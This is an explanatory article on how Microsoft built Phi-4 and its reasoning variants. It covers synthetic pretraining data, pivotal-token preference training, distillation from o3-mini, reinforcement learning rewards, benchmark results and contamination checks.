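# Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning: Microsoft's small language models trained on synthetic data

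## What is Phi-4, and how was its training data made?

Phi-4 is a language model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Microsoft Research developed the model, which was released on 12 December 2024, according to Microsoft's *phi-4* model card. It was small for its time, at a fifth of the size of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Microsoft (2025) pitched it in a January handout for settings with limited memory, since it runs on a single graphics processor (GPU). Unusually, more than half of its training text came from other language models.

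Microsoft developed two more models of the same size from Phi-4. The first, Phi-4-reasoning, was released on 30 April 2025, according to its data summary (Microsoft, 2025). In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report that they made it by training Phi-4 on worked answers, all generated with OpenAI's o3-mini, to more than 1.4 million prompts. They then briefly trained it further on about 6,000 mathematics problems to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

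A language model handles text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token. An epoch is one full pass through a dataset. Synthetic data is training text that a language model wrote or rewrote. Text by people, such as web pages, books and code, is called organic data. A synthetic example is usually generated from a seed, which is a passage or question included in the model's prompt. Microsoft counts direct rewordings of filtered web pages separately, as web rewrites.

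A teacher model is one whose outputs help train another model, and distillation means training the newer model to imitate those outputs. After pretraining, Phi-4 went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example responses to prompts, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. Phi-4-reasoning had more SFT on reasoning traces, the long step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also had a round of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers and a reward determines how training adjusts it. Training on text from other sources risks contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in the training data.

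### From phi-1 to Phi-4

The series began in June 2023 with phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for writing Python. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary code files make poor teaching material because many depend on other files and many only do things like set constants or lay out buttons. They wanted training data that resembled a good textbook, so they had GPT-4 grade about 100,000 code samples for educational value, trained a simple classifier on the grades, and used it to cut more than 35 billion tokens of code to about 6 billion. They also had GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises.

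The finished model scored 50.6% on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, against 33.6% for StarCoder, a model about twelve times larger. Both figures are pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. In trials with a 350-million-parameter version, filtering the code raised the score from 12.19% to 17.68%, and adding the synthetic textbooks raised it only to 20.12%. The synthetic exercises raised the full-size model's score much more, from 29% to 50.6%, but both the exercises and the test consist of completing a Python function from its description.

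Gunasekar and colleagues also found that a language model asked repeatedly for a textbook tends to write much the same one each time, a problem every later Phi team had to handle. They therefore varied the prompts, specifying different topics and audiences for the textbooks and different function names for the exercises.

A few months later, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the method from code to common sense and general knowledge in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. They chose 20,000 topics for phi-1.5 and generated roughly 20 billion tokens of "textbook-like" text from them. The only non-synthetic training data was phi-1's 6 billion tokens of filtered code. A variant that the team also trained on filtered web pages scored higher on HumanEval, 41.4% against 34.1%, and Microsoft combined synthetic text with web data for phi-2, released that December.

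By phi-3, most of the training text came from the web. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two phases of pretraining. The first used mostly web pages to teach general knowledge, and the second combined a more heavily filtered selection of those pages with synthetic data to teach reasoning. The filtering took into account a small model's limited capacity. For example, the result of a particular Premier League match might be useful to a frontier model, but in a small one it takes up room that reasoning could use. The largest model of this design, phi-3-medium, had 14 billion parameters and trained on 4.8 trillion tokens. On some tests, performance improved much less from 7 to 14 billion parameters than from 3.8 to 7 billion, and the report suggests that the data mixture may not yet have suited the larger size.

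Phi-4 is in effect a second attempt at that size with different data. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes an architecture almost unchanged from phi-3-medium's. Phi-4 has a new tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) with better support for languages other than English, and each token can draw on the whole 4,000-token window, where phi-3-medium used a sliding window of 2,000. After pretraining, a shorter stage called midtraining used another 250 billion tokens to extend the window to 16,000.

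According to its model card, Microsoft trained Phi-4 on 9.8 trillion tokens over 21 days, using 1,920 Nvidia H100 GPUs. That is about twice as many tokens as phi-3-medium, and nearly a million GPU-hours, compared with 770 on an older chip for phi-1's pretraining. Because Phi-4 differs from phi-3-medium in both the amount of training and the kind of data, comparing the two models can't show how much each change mattered.

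### Why train on text from a model?

Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic data is sometimes preferable to real data, not just a cheap substitute for it, and give two reasons.

One advantage of synthetic data is the order in which it is written. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, but people go back, insert and rearrange as they write. A human solution to a mathematics problem may open with the final answer, because its author worked the problem out elsewhere first. A model training on that solution has to predict the answer before it has seen any of the working, which is practically impossible for a hard problem. When a language model writes the solution, it generates each token from the earlier ones, so the steps tend to come in an order that another model can learn. Abdin and colleagues call this a form of "spoonfeeding".

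The argument holds best for text that a model writes from scratch. In most of Phi-4's pipeline, the generating model also had a seed passage in its prompt, and sometimes a critique of its earlier draft. If the finished example leaves out that material, some of its tokens depend on text Phi-4 never sees. This is a milder form of the problem with human writing, where the writer's rough work is hidden.

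The other reason for using synthetic data is that it can resemble the chats in which people use Phi-4. Web forum posts are written in a very different style from the model's replies. If a fact occurs only in forum posts, Abdin and colleagues argue, the pretrained model will assign it a low probability in a chat. Rewriting the fact in the style of a chat assistant makes the model more likely to produce it there. They argue for both reasons but report no experiment that isolates either one.

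### The pipeline, step by step

The team built 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, each with its own seeds and sequence of prompts. They drew on the techniques below, though a given dataset might use only some.

The seeds for the synthetic data came from web pages, books and code repositories. The team first looked for pages with educational potential, then split them into passages and scored each for factual and reasoning content. One sample in the report's appendix is a passage about genetic variants and disease, with labels for its complexity, the obscurity of its facts and each step of its reasoning. Small errors in a seed could badly damage the documents generated from it, so the team wrote its own web-page converter to keep equations and code intact.

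**Choosing questions.** The team also collected questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or too vague if all the answers differed. They kept questions where most but not all of the answers agreed, and used the majority answer as the reference for checking later solutions. This needs no human marking, but if the model makes the same mistake in most of its answers, that mistake becomes the reference answer.

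**Extracting questions and answers.** Many good arguments in books and scientific papers aren't written as questions and answers, so a language model looked for chains of deduction in the text, picked out the main steps and rewrote them in that form. Abdin and colleagues found that this could teach a model far more than the original text did, "if done correctly".

Microsoft used further prompts to rewrite passages as exercises, discussions or structured reasoning tasks. Some became conversations with many turns. Others became fill-in-the-gap exercises, in which the pipeline removed part of a text or program and prompted a model to infer the missing part.

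**Critique and revision.** A model then criticised its own draft against a set of criteria and rewrote it, sometimes more than once.

For code, the team often used instruction reversal. They took an existing piece of code, had a model write an instruction that might have called for it, and placed that instruction before the code. They then regenerated code from the instruction and kept only the pairs in which the new code was close to the original.

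Synthetic code had to run and pass tests. The team describes its checks on scientific material much less clearly, saying only that it extracted questions by a method "designed to ensure high relevance, groundedness, and difficulty balance".

The team also gathered tens of millions of human-written problems, which it found substantially more effective than synthetic ones. Many of the solutions were wrong or missing, so the team used model-written answers chosen by majority vote instead. Much of the question-and-answer data therefore pairs a human question with a synthetic answer.

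### One exercise through three drafts

The appendix to the Phi-4 report includes a transcript of the critique-and-revision step. The seed is an excerpt from a scientific paper on stress and DNA methylation, the chemical marking of DNA that affects how active a gene is. The excerpt recommends that future studies repeat the paper's findings on two genes, OXTR and BDNF, and examine more stress-related genes. The task is to turn the excerpt into a reading exercise that would challenge advanced undergraduates in genetics, with wrong options plausible enough to mislead a careless reader.

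The first draft is a multiple-choice question about what one can conclude from studies of both bad and good experiences. The answer marked correct is that differing methylation patterns "reveal bidirectional sensitivity". The question scores 1 for outside knowledge in the critique, because a student could answer it from the excerpt alone, and 2 for the plausibility of its wrong options. The critique recommends adding ideas from outside the text.

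The second draft is therefore about cortisol and the hormonal system that controls the body's stress response, with a question on how cortisol could influence "classical and non-classical epigenetic changes". The critique again gives a 1, this time for difficulty, and suggests more specialised concepts, including the stretches of DNA through which cortisol-like hormones act on genes. The transcript contains only a plan for the third draft, which is to add these concepts and sharpen the wrong options.

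The loop clearly makes the exercise harder, but it is less certain that it makes it better. The marked answer in the second draft is that cortisol's dynamic role "enriches research paradigms", which barely answers a question about how a hormone affects DNA. The question has also moved away from the excerpt, at least as abridged in the appendix. Abdin and colleagues describe the criteria for this step as focused on reasoning and factual accuracy, yet none of the scores in their example measures whether the marked answer is true. This is a single transcript chosen to illustrate a method, so it doesn't show how often such problems occur across hundreds of billions of tokens.

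### The mixture

The team settled the proportions of the pretraining data by trial runs on smaller models. Abdin and colleagues give the final mixture as follows.

| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Epochs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Web rewrites | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic data | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code (organic and synthetic) | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
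| Acquired sources, such as academic texts and books | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The number of epochs follows from the other columns. Pretraining used about 10 trillion tokens, and 40% of that is 4 trillion. Only 290 billion different tokens of this synthetic data existed, so the model had to go through them repeatedly:

4,000 billion ÷ 290 billion ≈ 13.8 epochs.

(With the model card's 9.8 trillion the result would be 13.5, so the table seems to rest on the rounder figure.)

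Synthetic data makes up most of what Phi-4 trained on because it was repeated more often than the other data. The two synthetic rows hold 580 billion of the roughly 3.3 trillion unique tokens, or about 18%, but account for 55% of the training tokens. The true share is higher, because the code row also includes an unspecified amount of synthetic code.

Abdin and colleagues write that the 50 types of synthetic dataset total about 400 billion tokens. This matches neither the 290 billion in the table's main synthetic row nor the 580 billion when web rewrites are added. The 400 billion may include synthetic code and exclude web rewrites, but they give no breakdown to confirm this.

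### Which model wrote it, and what did Microsoft release?

Abdin and colleagues call OpenAI's GPT-4o the teacher of Phi-4, but they don't say that it wrote the synthetic pretraining data. They describe using GPT-4o to make data only for the stages after pretraining. It generated questions, answers and refusals for training Phi-4 to admit when it doesn't know something, and it wrote some of the responses for preference training and judged which were better. It also served as a grader and a simulated user in several evaluations. They don't name the models that produced the 50 types of synthetic dataset, the web rewrites, the synthetic code, the labels for filtering web pages or the candidate responses for SFT.

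The word "teacher" is imprecise. Abdin and colleagues describe the earlier Phi models as largely distilling GPT-4, but for phi-1, GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic text and GPT-4 only graded code samples.

Phi-4's weights, its trained parameters, are freely available under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and build on the model, including commercially. Phi-4-reasoning has the same licence. Microsoft first offered Phi-4 in December 2024 on its Azure AI Foundry platform under a research licence, according to Weights & Biases' *Microsoft releases Phi-4*. The weights reached the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 8 January 2025, according to an update to The Decoder's *Microsoft releases full Phi-4 model with weights under MIT license* (2024).

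Microsoft has not released the training data. The European Open Source AI Index, in its *Phi* entry (2026), found no pretraining or post-training datasets for either model, and no training code. A few sources can still be identified. Abdin and colleagues mention repositories such as PubMed Central and GitHub, and an example in their appendix lists orca-math-word-problems-200k, a public collection of math word problems, as a training dataset.

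European law may eventually lead Microsoft to disclose more about Phi-4's training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. In the template's section on synthetic data, the Commission asks developers to name the models that generated it, if those models are on the market. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

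In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) posted a data summary for Phi-4 that broadly follows this form. Its entire answer to whether synthetic data was used in training is "Yes". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, graded five such documents and gave Phi-4's the lowest marks, 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. They add that Microsoft never labelled the document as the summary the Act requires, so it may not be the final version. The AI Accountability Lab, in its *Phi-4* evaluation (2026), still had the same version on file at the end of March. Microsoft (2025) was more specific in its summary for phi-2, dated ten days after the Phi-4 summary, which names GPT-3.5 as the source of that model's synthetic text.

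## How were the models taught to solve problems after pretraining?

Pretraining taught Phi-4 to continue text, so it needed further training to answer users. In the Phi-4 report, Abdin and colleagues describe three more stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and followed by two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO). For SFT, they gathered prompts from public datasets and synthetic sources, generated several responses to each, and had a language model pick the best. This stage used about 8 billion tokens covering mathematics, code, reasoning, conversation and safety, including some material in 40 languages.

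DPO adds a worse response for comparison. But when a solution is hundreds of tokens long, it is hard to tell which part made it better or worse. For the first round of DPO, the team developed pivotal token search, a method that looks for the tokens responsible.

### Pivotal token search

Abdin and colleagues illustrate the idea with GPT-4o's solution to a competition problem. GPT-4o's chance of reaching the right answer was 0.31 before it wrote anything, and a few tokens then changed that chance sharply. Success became likely when it wrote "negative", where it would more often have written "product". Later it wrote "(a", which made failure a real risk again.

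Ordinary DPO would treat this whole solution as the preferred response and make all its tokens more likely, including the "(a" that made a wrong answer more likely. GPT-4o had assigned that token a probability of only 0.12, so training would reinforce it especially strongly. Many other unlikely tokens in the solution had little effect on the outcome and would add noise to the training.

The search works as follows.

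1. Take a problem with a checkable answer and a complete solution to it.
2. Estimate the chance of success at the start and end of a stretch of the solution. To do this, cut the solution off at each point, have the model finish it many times, and count the correct results. Test suites check code, and known answers check mathematics.
3. If the two chances differ by less than a set threshold, stop there. Otherwise split the stretch in two and repeat the process on each part, down to single tokens.
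4. Keep the single tokens that shift the chance sharply. For each one, build a preference pair whose prompt is the question plus the solution so far. The preferred response is one token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected response is one token that lowers it.

Splitting the solution avoids sampling completions after every token, but it can miss some pivotal tokens. If one token raises the chance of success and a later one in the same stretch lowers it by as much, the chance is the same at both ends and the search of that stretch stops. Pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard problems, so the team used only problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time.

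A rejected token can begin a valid solution. In one of the team's examples, the model can solve an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn, but it succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies. Training on this pair teaches Phi-4 to choose the method it carries out more reliably.

The first round used about 250,000 pairs. More than half came from general multiple-choice questions, and about 77,000 came from mathematics. The second round, judge-guided DPO, used about 850,000 pairs of full responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself. GPT-4o scored each response for accuracy, style and detail, and the team used the scores to label the preferred response in each pair.

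Abdin and colleagues tested the rounds separately and together:

| Test | After SFT | First round only | Second round only | Both rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard (chat, marked by a GPT-4 model) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |

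The whole gain on MATH came from the pivotal-token round. The judge's round helped most on ArenaHard, where a similar model grades the answers. It also lowered the DROP score considerably, although Abdin and colleagues doubt that this score reflects real performance. The GPQA figures need some caution because the test has only 198 questions, so the rise from 53.6 to 56.1 amounts to five more correct answers. The team didn't run ordinary DPO with full solutions to the same problems, so the table can't show how much of the first round's benefit came from isolating single tokens and how much from the problems themselves.

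### Teachable prompts and o3-mini's traces

Phi-4 could write out its steps, but nobody had trained it to reason at length, check its work and try again. To teach it this, Abdin and colleagues trained the finished Phi-4 on solutions from o3-mini, as they describe in the Phi-4-reasoning report. Starting instead from the version before SFT and DPO gave similar reasoning scores but slightly worse safety scores.

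Microsoft's researchers looked for "teachable" prompts at the edge of Phi-4's ability, since a model gains little from problems it already solves. For prompts without an answer key, they used a strong model's most common answer, as they had for Phi-4's pretraining data. They then measured how often a weaker model, such as Phi-4 or GPT-4o, agreed with that answer, and kept prompts with a meaningful gap between the two models. Language models also rated the number and complexity of the reasoning steps each prompt needed, which helped filter out questions that only tested recall.

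Abdin and colleagues don't give the size of the gap or name the strong model. If the strong model is usually wrong and Phi-4 is right, the disagreement between the two models also looks like room for improvement.

The team rewrote some of the prompts, including proof problems, so that a program could check the answer. In their example, points M and N lie on sides AB and BC of a triangle ABC. Triangles AMC and CNA have equal perimeters, as do ANB and CMB, and the task is to prove that ABC is isosceles. The rewritten version adds that AB is 13 and BC is 10, and the task becomes finding the length of AC.

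This version has no solution. Once the shared lengths cancel, the original conditions become AM + MC = CN + NA and AM + NA = CN + MC. Then MC = NA and AM = CN, so triangles AMC and CNA are congruent and the angles at A and C are equal. AB must therefore equal BC, so their lengths can't be 13 and 10. The language model that rewrote the problem probably took "isosceles" to mean that AC must match one of the other two sides. Abdin and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, though one example can't show how common such errors are.

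Adding synthetic mathematics prompts to problems from the web still raised scores by 3 to 10 points on the 2022 to 2024 papers of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The team designed these prompts to encourage short, exact final answers, so part of the gain may come from clearer answers rather than better mathematical ability.

The roughly 1.4 million prompt-response pairs contained 8.3 billion unique tokens, or nearly 6,000 per pair. Training covered 16 billion tokens, about two passes through the data. The team doubled Phi-4's context window to 32,000 tokens to make room for long reasoning traces, and used two spare tokens to mark where each trace begins and ends.

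The team also had to decide how often to repeat each source. They tuned the mathematics mixture on its own until scores stopped rising, did the same for code, and then combined the two sets of data weights. The combined mixture kept the gains in both subjects, so the team didn't have to search through every combination of the two.

For safety prompts, the team gave o3-mini written guidelines and then removed them from the training examples, so that Phi-4-reasoning would learn the behaviour without the instructions. As a side effect, the model tends to recite versions of the guidelines in its reasoning.

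### The choice of teacher and prompts

Abdin and colleagues compared a few models as teachers. Traces from o3-mini at medium reasoning effort worked about as well as those from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open model, and used fewer tokens. At high effort, o3-mini was consistently a better teacher, but its longer traces also made Phi-4-reasoning's answers longer.

Later studies found that a stronger teacher model often does not produce a stronger student. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, mostly training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples at a time. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on several of the tests. When the training questions were in mathematics, students of QwQ-32B averaged 44.2 across mathematics, code and science, compared with 41.6 for students of DeepSeek-R1.

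Phi-4-reasoning-plus did worst of the three teachers, with an average of 30.6. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that it was also the worst of 11 teachers for each of five students from the Qwen and Llama families. Its own ability doesn't explain this, because Magistral-Small, which scored slightly lower on the same mathematics tests (71.0 against 72.7), taught all five students better.

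Yang and colleagues argue that a trace has to suit the student, and propose a way to measure this. For each token in the trace, they take its rank in the student's list of likely next tokens and its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives it. They divide the average rank by the average surprisal. The ratio is low when a trace contains tokens that the student wouldn't usually choose but still ranks near the top. In their experiments, the ratio predicted the students' later scores with an average correlation of 0.86.

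*TraceForge* (2026) rewrote a teacher's traces in a style familiar to the student, keeping the same questions and final answers. Training on the rewritten traces gave scores 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than training on the teacher's originals. This is more direct evidence that style matters, because little else differed between the two sets of traces.

Despite these results, Microsoft's choice of o3-mini may have suited Phi-4 particularly well, since Phi-4 had already trained on responses from other OpenAI models. Abdin and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their comparison supports o3-mini as a teacher for Phi-4 but provides little evidence about which teacher would suit another model.

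The evidence on filtering prompts is more mixed. Guha and colleagues found that the best filters beat random selection by 4 points for mathematics and 6 for code. The mathematics filter kept the questions that drew the longest responses, and the code filter kept those that a language model rated hardest. This supports choosing demanding prompts, but neither filter selects prompts at the edge of a particular student's ability. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) is closer to Microsoft's approach because it defines difficulty relative to the student, on the grounds that a model can't absorb reasoning that is too hard and learns little from reasoning that is too easy.

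However, *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning with images and text, found that filtering by difficulty and filtering by length each lowered scores. It attributes the drop to filtering making the answers less varied.

The right difficulty may also depend on how long training lasts. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained student models on the teacher answers to which the students assigned either the highest or the lowest probability. An 8-billion-parameter student scored higher on nine of ten tests with the high-probability answers after one epoch, but after five epochs it scored higher on nine of ten with the low-probability answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter student never gained from the low-probability answers. Dang and colleagues selected answers rather than prompts, but their results suggest that whether an example is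 "teachable" depends on the model and how long it trains. Abdin and colleagues call their own filtering crucial but don't publish scores for training without it.

### Reinforcement learning for Phi-4-reasoning-plus

For the RL stage that turned Phi-4-reasoning into Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the team used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

At each step, the model attempted 64 mathematics problems eight times each. GRPO compares every attempt with the other seven at the same problem. Its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

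advantage = (reward − mean reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards.

Suppose two attempts earn 1.0 and six earn −0.5. The mean is −0.125, so the two good attempts have an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from that problem. Like pivotal token search, GRPO therefore depends on problems the model solves only some of the time. Other terms in the formula limit how much one step can change the model and keep it close to its starting point.

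The team drew the problems from a pool of 72,401 and kept the model from step 90, which had the best score on AIME 2024. By then it had trained on 5,760 problems (90 steps of 64), which Abdin and colleagues report as "about 6,000", and had generated about 46,000 solutions. Training longer brought no further gain.

The main part of the reward depends on whether the answer is correct and on its length. For a correct answer of L tokens, where L is between 25,600 and the limit of 31,744, the reward is

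0.5 + 0.25 × (1 + cos(πρ)), with ρ = (L − 25,600) ÷ 6,144.

For a correct answer of 28,672 tokens, ρ is one half, so the cosine is zero and the reward is 0.75. A similar curve applies to wrong answers of up to 3,702 tokens.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | up to 25,600 | 1.0 |
| Correct | 28,672 | 0.75 |
| Correct | 31,744 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | close to 0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 1,851 | −0.75 |
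| Wrong | 3,702 or more | −0.5 |

An answer cut off by the length limit gets −0.5, the same as a long wrong answer, and one with a malformed reasoning section gets −1.0. A separate, smaller penalty discourages repeated phrases.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus ended up writing answers about 1.5 times as long as Phi-4-reasoning's. This is unsurprising because the reward doesn't penalize a correct answer for length until it reaches 25,600 tokens, and extra working can turn a wrong answer into a correct one, which raises the reward by 1.5 points. During training, AIME scores and answer length rose closely together.

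Wrong answers lengthened faster than correct ones, which Abdin and colleagues attribute to the milder penalty for long wrong answers. That can only be part of the reason, because the penalty stops shrinking at 3,702 tokens and the average SFT example was longer than that. Another likely cause is that GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker correction per token than a short one with the same advantage.

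Outside mathematics, the longer answers improved scores much less. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 53.8 to 53.1, and GPQA rose from 67.1 to 69.3, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Answers to calendar-planning and maze problems also grew longer without becoming more accurate overall. Exceptions included gains of about 5 points on route planning and nearly 6 on ArenaHard. The training run included no code and rewarded only mathematics, and the team chose the final version by a mathematics score.

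### Did Phi-4-reasoning learn a skill or a format?

Abdin and colleagues argue that SFT taught the model to reason rather than just to produce text that looks like reasoning. The model began using the reasoning markers very early in training, but its scores on AIME 2024 and GPQA kept rising long afterwards. They suggest that the improvement should have stopped sooner if the model had learned only the format. They also conclude from hand-picked examples outside the training data that the models acquired reasoning as a "robust and transferable meta-skill". Microsoft's *Phi-Reasoning* (2025), a later article about the models, repeats the claim.

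The rising scores show that the model learned more than where to put the markers. But both tests are about mathematics and science, which the training data covered heavily, so they can't show that the ability carries over to other kinds of problems.

The planning tests are better evidence. In one, the model has to find the shortest route through a set of places. In another, 3SAT, it has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, and in a third, it has to find a meeting time that fits several people's calendars. The team didn't aim its training at any of these, yet the two reasoning models scored 30 to 60 points higher than Phi-4. Each test has 800 to 2,000 problems, so chance can't explain differences of that size. The route and 3SAT tests were also new and unreleased, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

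What Phi-4-reasoning transferred to the planning tests is less clear. Phi-4 could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer in these tests, while the reasoning models could write 32,768. On a calendar problem, it helps to check the possible times one by one against the constraints. Phi-4-reasoning may have learned this general habit from mathematics and code, and it had enough tokens to use it. The team could have tested this by giving Phi-4 the same total number of tokens, spread over several attempts, but they report no such comparison for the planning tests.

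The tasks may also be more similar to the training data than they seem. Abdin and colleagues call them "nominally" outside the training domains, but the SFT data included logic puzzles and code, and route planning and 3SAT are standard topics in computer science. Without the dataset, nobody outside Microsoft can check how similar the training problems were to these tasks.

Other research raises doubts about how far such training transfers. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), models trained on a reasoning model's traces learned to answer questions about what a program would have done under different conditions. They still did well on longer programs, but the gains shrank when the structure changed, for example to programs with loops or math problems in ordinary language, and in most of these cases the models did worse than before training. Their training was much narrower than Phi-4-reasoning's,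 so the result doesn't contradict Microsoft's scores, but it shows that learning from long traces doesn't guarantee a general skill.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) offers a more direct way to investigate this. It compares how likely the teacher, the original student and the distilled model are to produce each step of the distilled model's answer. A step that the teacher is much more likely to produce than the original student is probably came from the teacher. Applying this method to the planning problems could show whether Phi-4-reasoning was still using o3-mini's methods or mostly relying on what Phi-4 could already do.

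## How good were the mathematics results, and were the tests clean?

Phi-4 and its reasoning versions scored unusually well on mathematics for models of their size. Their scores were still high on contests that Microsoft says took place after it had collected the training data. Microsoft also searched that data for leaked test questions, but this is weaker evidence that the tests were clean because the search can miss reworded questions.

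### Phi-4 on MATH and the AMC

In the Phi-4 report by Abdin and colleagues, Phi-4 scores 80.4% on MATH, a public set of competition problems. Phi-3-medium scores 44.6%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scores 75.6% at the same size as Phi-4 and 80.0% at 72 billion parameters.

These scores partly reflect how a model presents its answers. Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.3% in Microsoft's test but 77% in Meta's, perhaps because the software Microsoft used is strict about format. Format may also explain some of the 36-point gap between phi-3-medium and Phi-4. When the team compared the two models straight after pretraining, with worked examples in the prompt to show the format, the gap was only 8.9 points. Later training probably explains much of the rest.

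MATH has been public since 2021, so its problems could easily turn up in training data. For a fresh test, the team used the November 2024 papers of the AMC 10 and AMC 12, the first contests in the selection for the US mathematical olympiad. Each paper has 25 multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, for a maximum of 150. A blank paper earns 37.5 points, and random guessing earns 30 on average.

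Microsoft reported that Phi-4 averaged 91.8 over the four papers, against 89.8 for Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. Phi-4 also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Phi-4, A Small AI Model With Big Math Skills*. If Phi-4 answered every question, 91.8 points means about 15 correct answers out of 25. The lead over Gemini, which Microsoft used to promote the model, equals only a third of a question per paper.

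The comparison also left out models that reason at length, such as Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which averaged 124.5 on the same tests. Abdin and colleagues put QwQ in a different class because it has more than twice as many parameters as Phi-4 and used four times as many tokens, so it needed about ten times as much computation to run.

### Scores of the reasoning models

Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus faced harder tests. AIME is the next stage after the AMC and has 30 problems a year. HMMT is a university-run tournament, also with 30 problems in the set used here. OmniMath is a collection of more than 4,000 olympiad-level problems. In the Phi-4-reasoning report, Abdin and colleagues give these pass@1 scores:

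| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT, February 2025 | OmniMath |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74.6 | 63.1 | 43.8 | 76.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 81.3 | 78.0 | 53.6 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 70.4 | 41.7 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 69.3 | 51.5 | 33.3 | 63.4 |
| o1 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 48.3 | 67.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 88.0 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 74.6 |

The other models' HMMT scores come from the public leaderboard that Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) describe in *MathArena*. Microsoft ran its own models 64 times on HMMT and 50 times on AIME 2025.

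Phi-4-reasoning-plus beat DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on three of the four tests. It also came within 5 points of o3-mini-high on AIME 2025. Both Phi models beat DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B on every test. That model has five times as many parameters as they do, and DeepSeek made it by training a Llama model on R1's answers.

On OmniMath, both Phi models appear to beat o3-mini-high, which is from the same family as their teacher model, but the o3-mini-high score may be a copying error. The report lists it as 74.6 with a standard deviation of 5.1 between runs, the same two numbers it lists for Phi-4-reasoning on AIME 2024. All the other standard deviations for OmniMath are below 1, as one would expect with thousands of problems. The Phi models could still be ahead, since Abdin and colleagues also write that o1 and o3-mini did poorly on OmniMath's geometry and discrete mathematics.

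### How Microsoft searched for leaked questions

For Phi-4, the team compared its training text with 20 benchmarks, including MATH. The method looks for shared runs of words:

1. Take every run of 13 consecutive words in a training text. If a benchmark contains the same run, mark the text as contaminated. Ignore runs on a list of common phrases, such as the standard wording of multiple-choice options.
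2. If there is no such match, take every run of seven words and count how many also occur in a given test item.
3. Divide the count by the number of seven-word runs in the training text or the test item, whichever has fewer.
4. Mark the text as contaminated if the highest ratio for any item reaches a set threshold. A lower threshold marks a partial match.

Abdin and colleagues don't give the thresholds, but they give an example. In a problem from the training data, the average weight of a boat's crew rises by 1.8 kg when a 71 kg man replaces a 53 kg man, and the task is to find the number of oarsmen. In a problem from AGIEval, a benchmark built from exam questions, there are ten oarsmen and the task is to find the new man's weight. The two problems share the 13 words "one of the crew who weighs 53 kg is replaced by a new", so the first step catches the match. They also share 15 runs of seven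 words, for a ratio of 0.39.

This was a useful catch, even though the two problems ask for different things. The training problem states the new man's weight, which is the answer to the test problem, so a model that had memorised the training problem could answer the test problem without doing any arithmetic.

A reworded version of the training problem would get through, such as "A rowing team's mean weight goes up by 1.8 kg after a 71 kg man takes the seat of a 53 kg rower. How big is the team?" The mathematics and numbers are the same as in the test problem, but the longest run of words the two share is far shorter than seven. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't work against rephrasing, "which leaves some uncertainty about the true extent of generalization".

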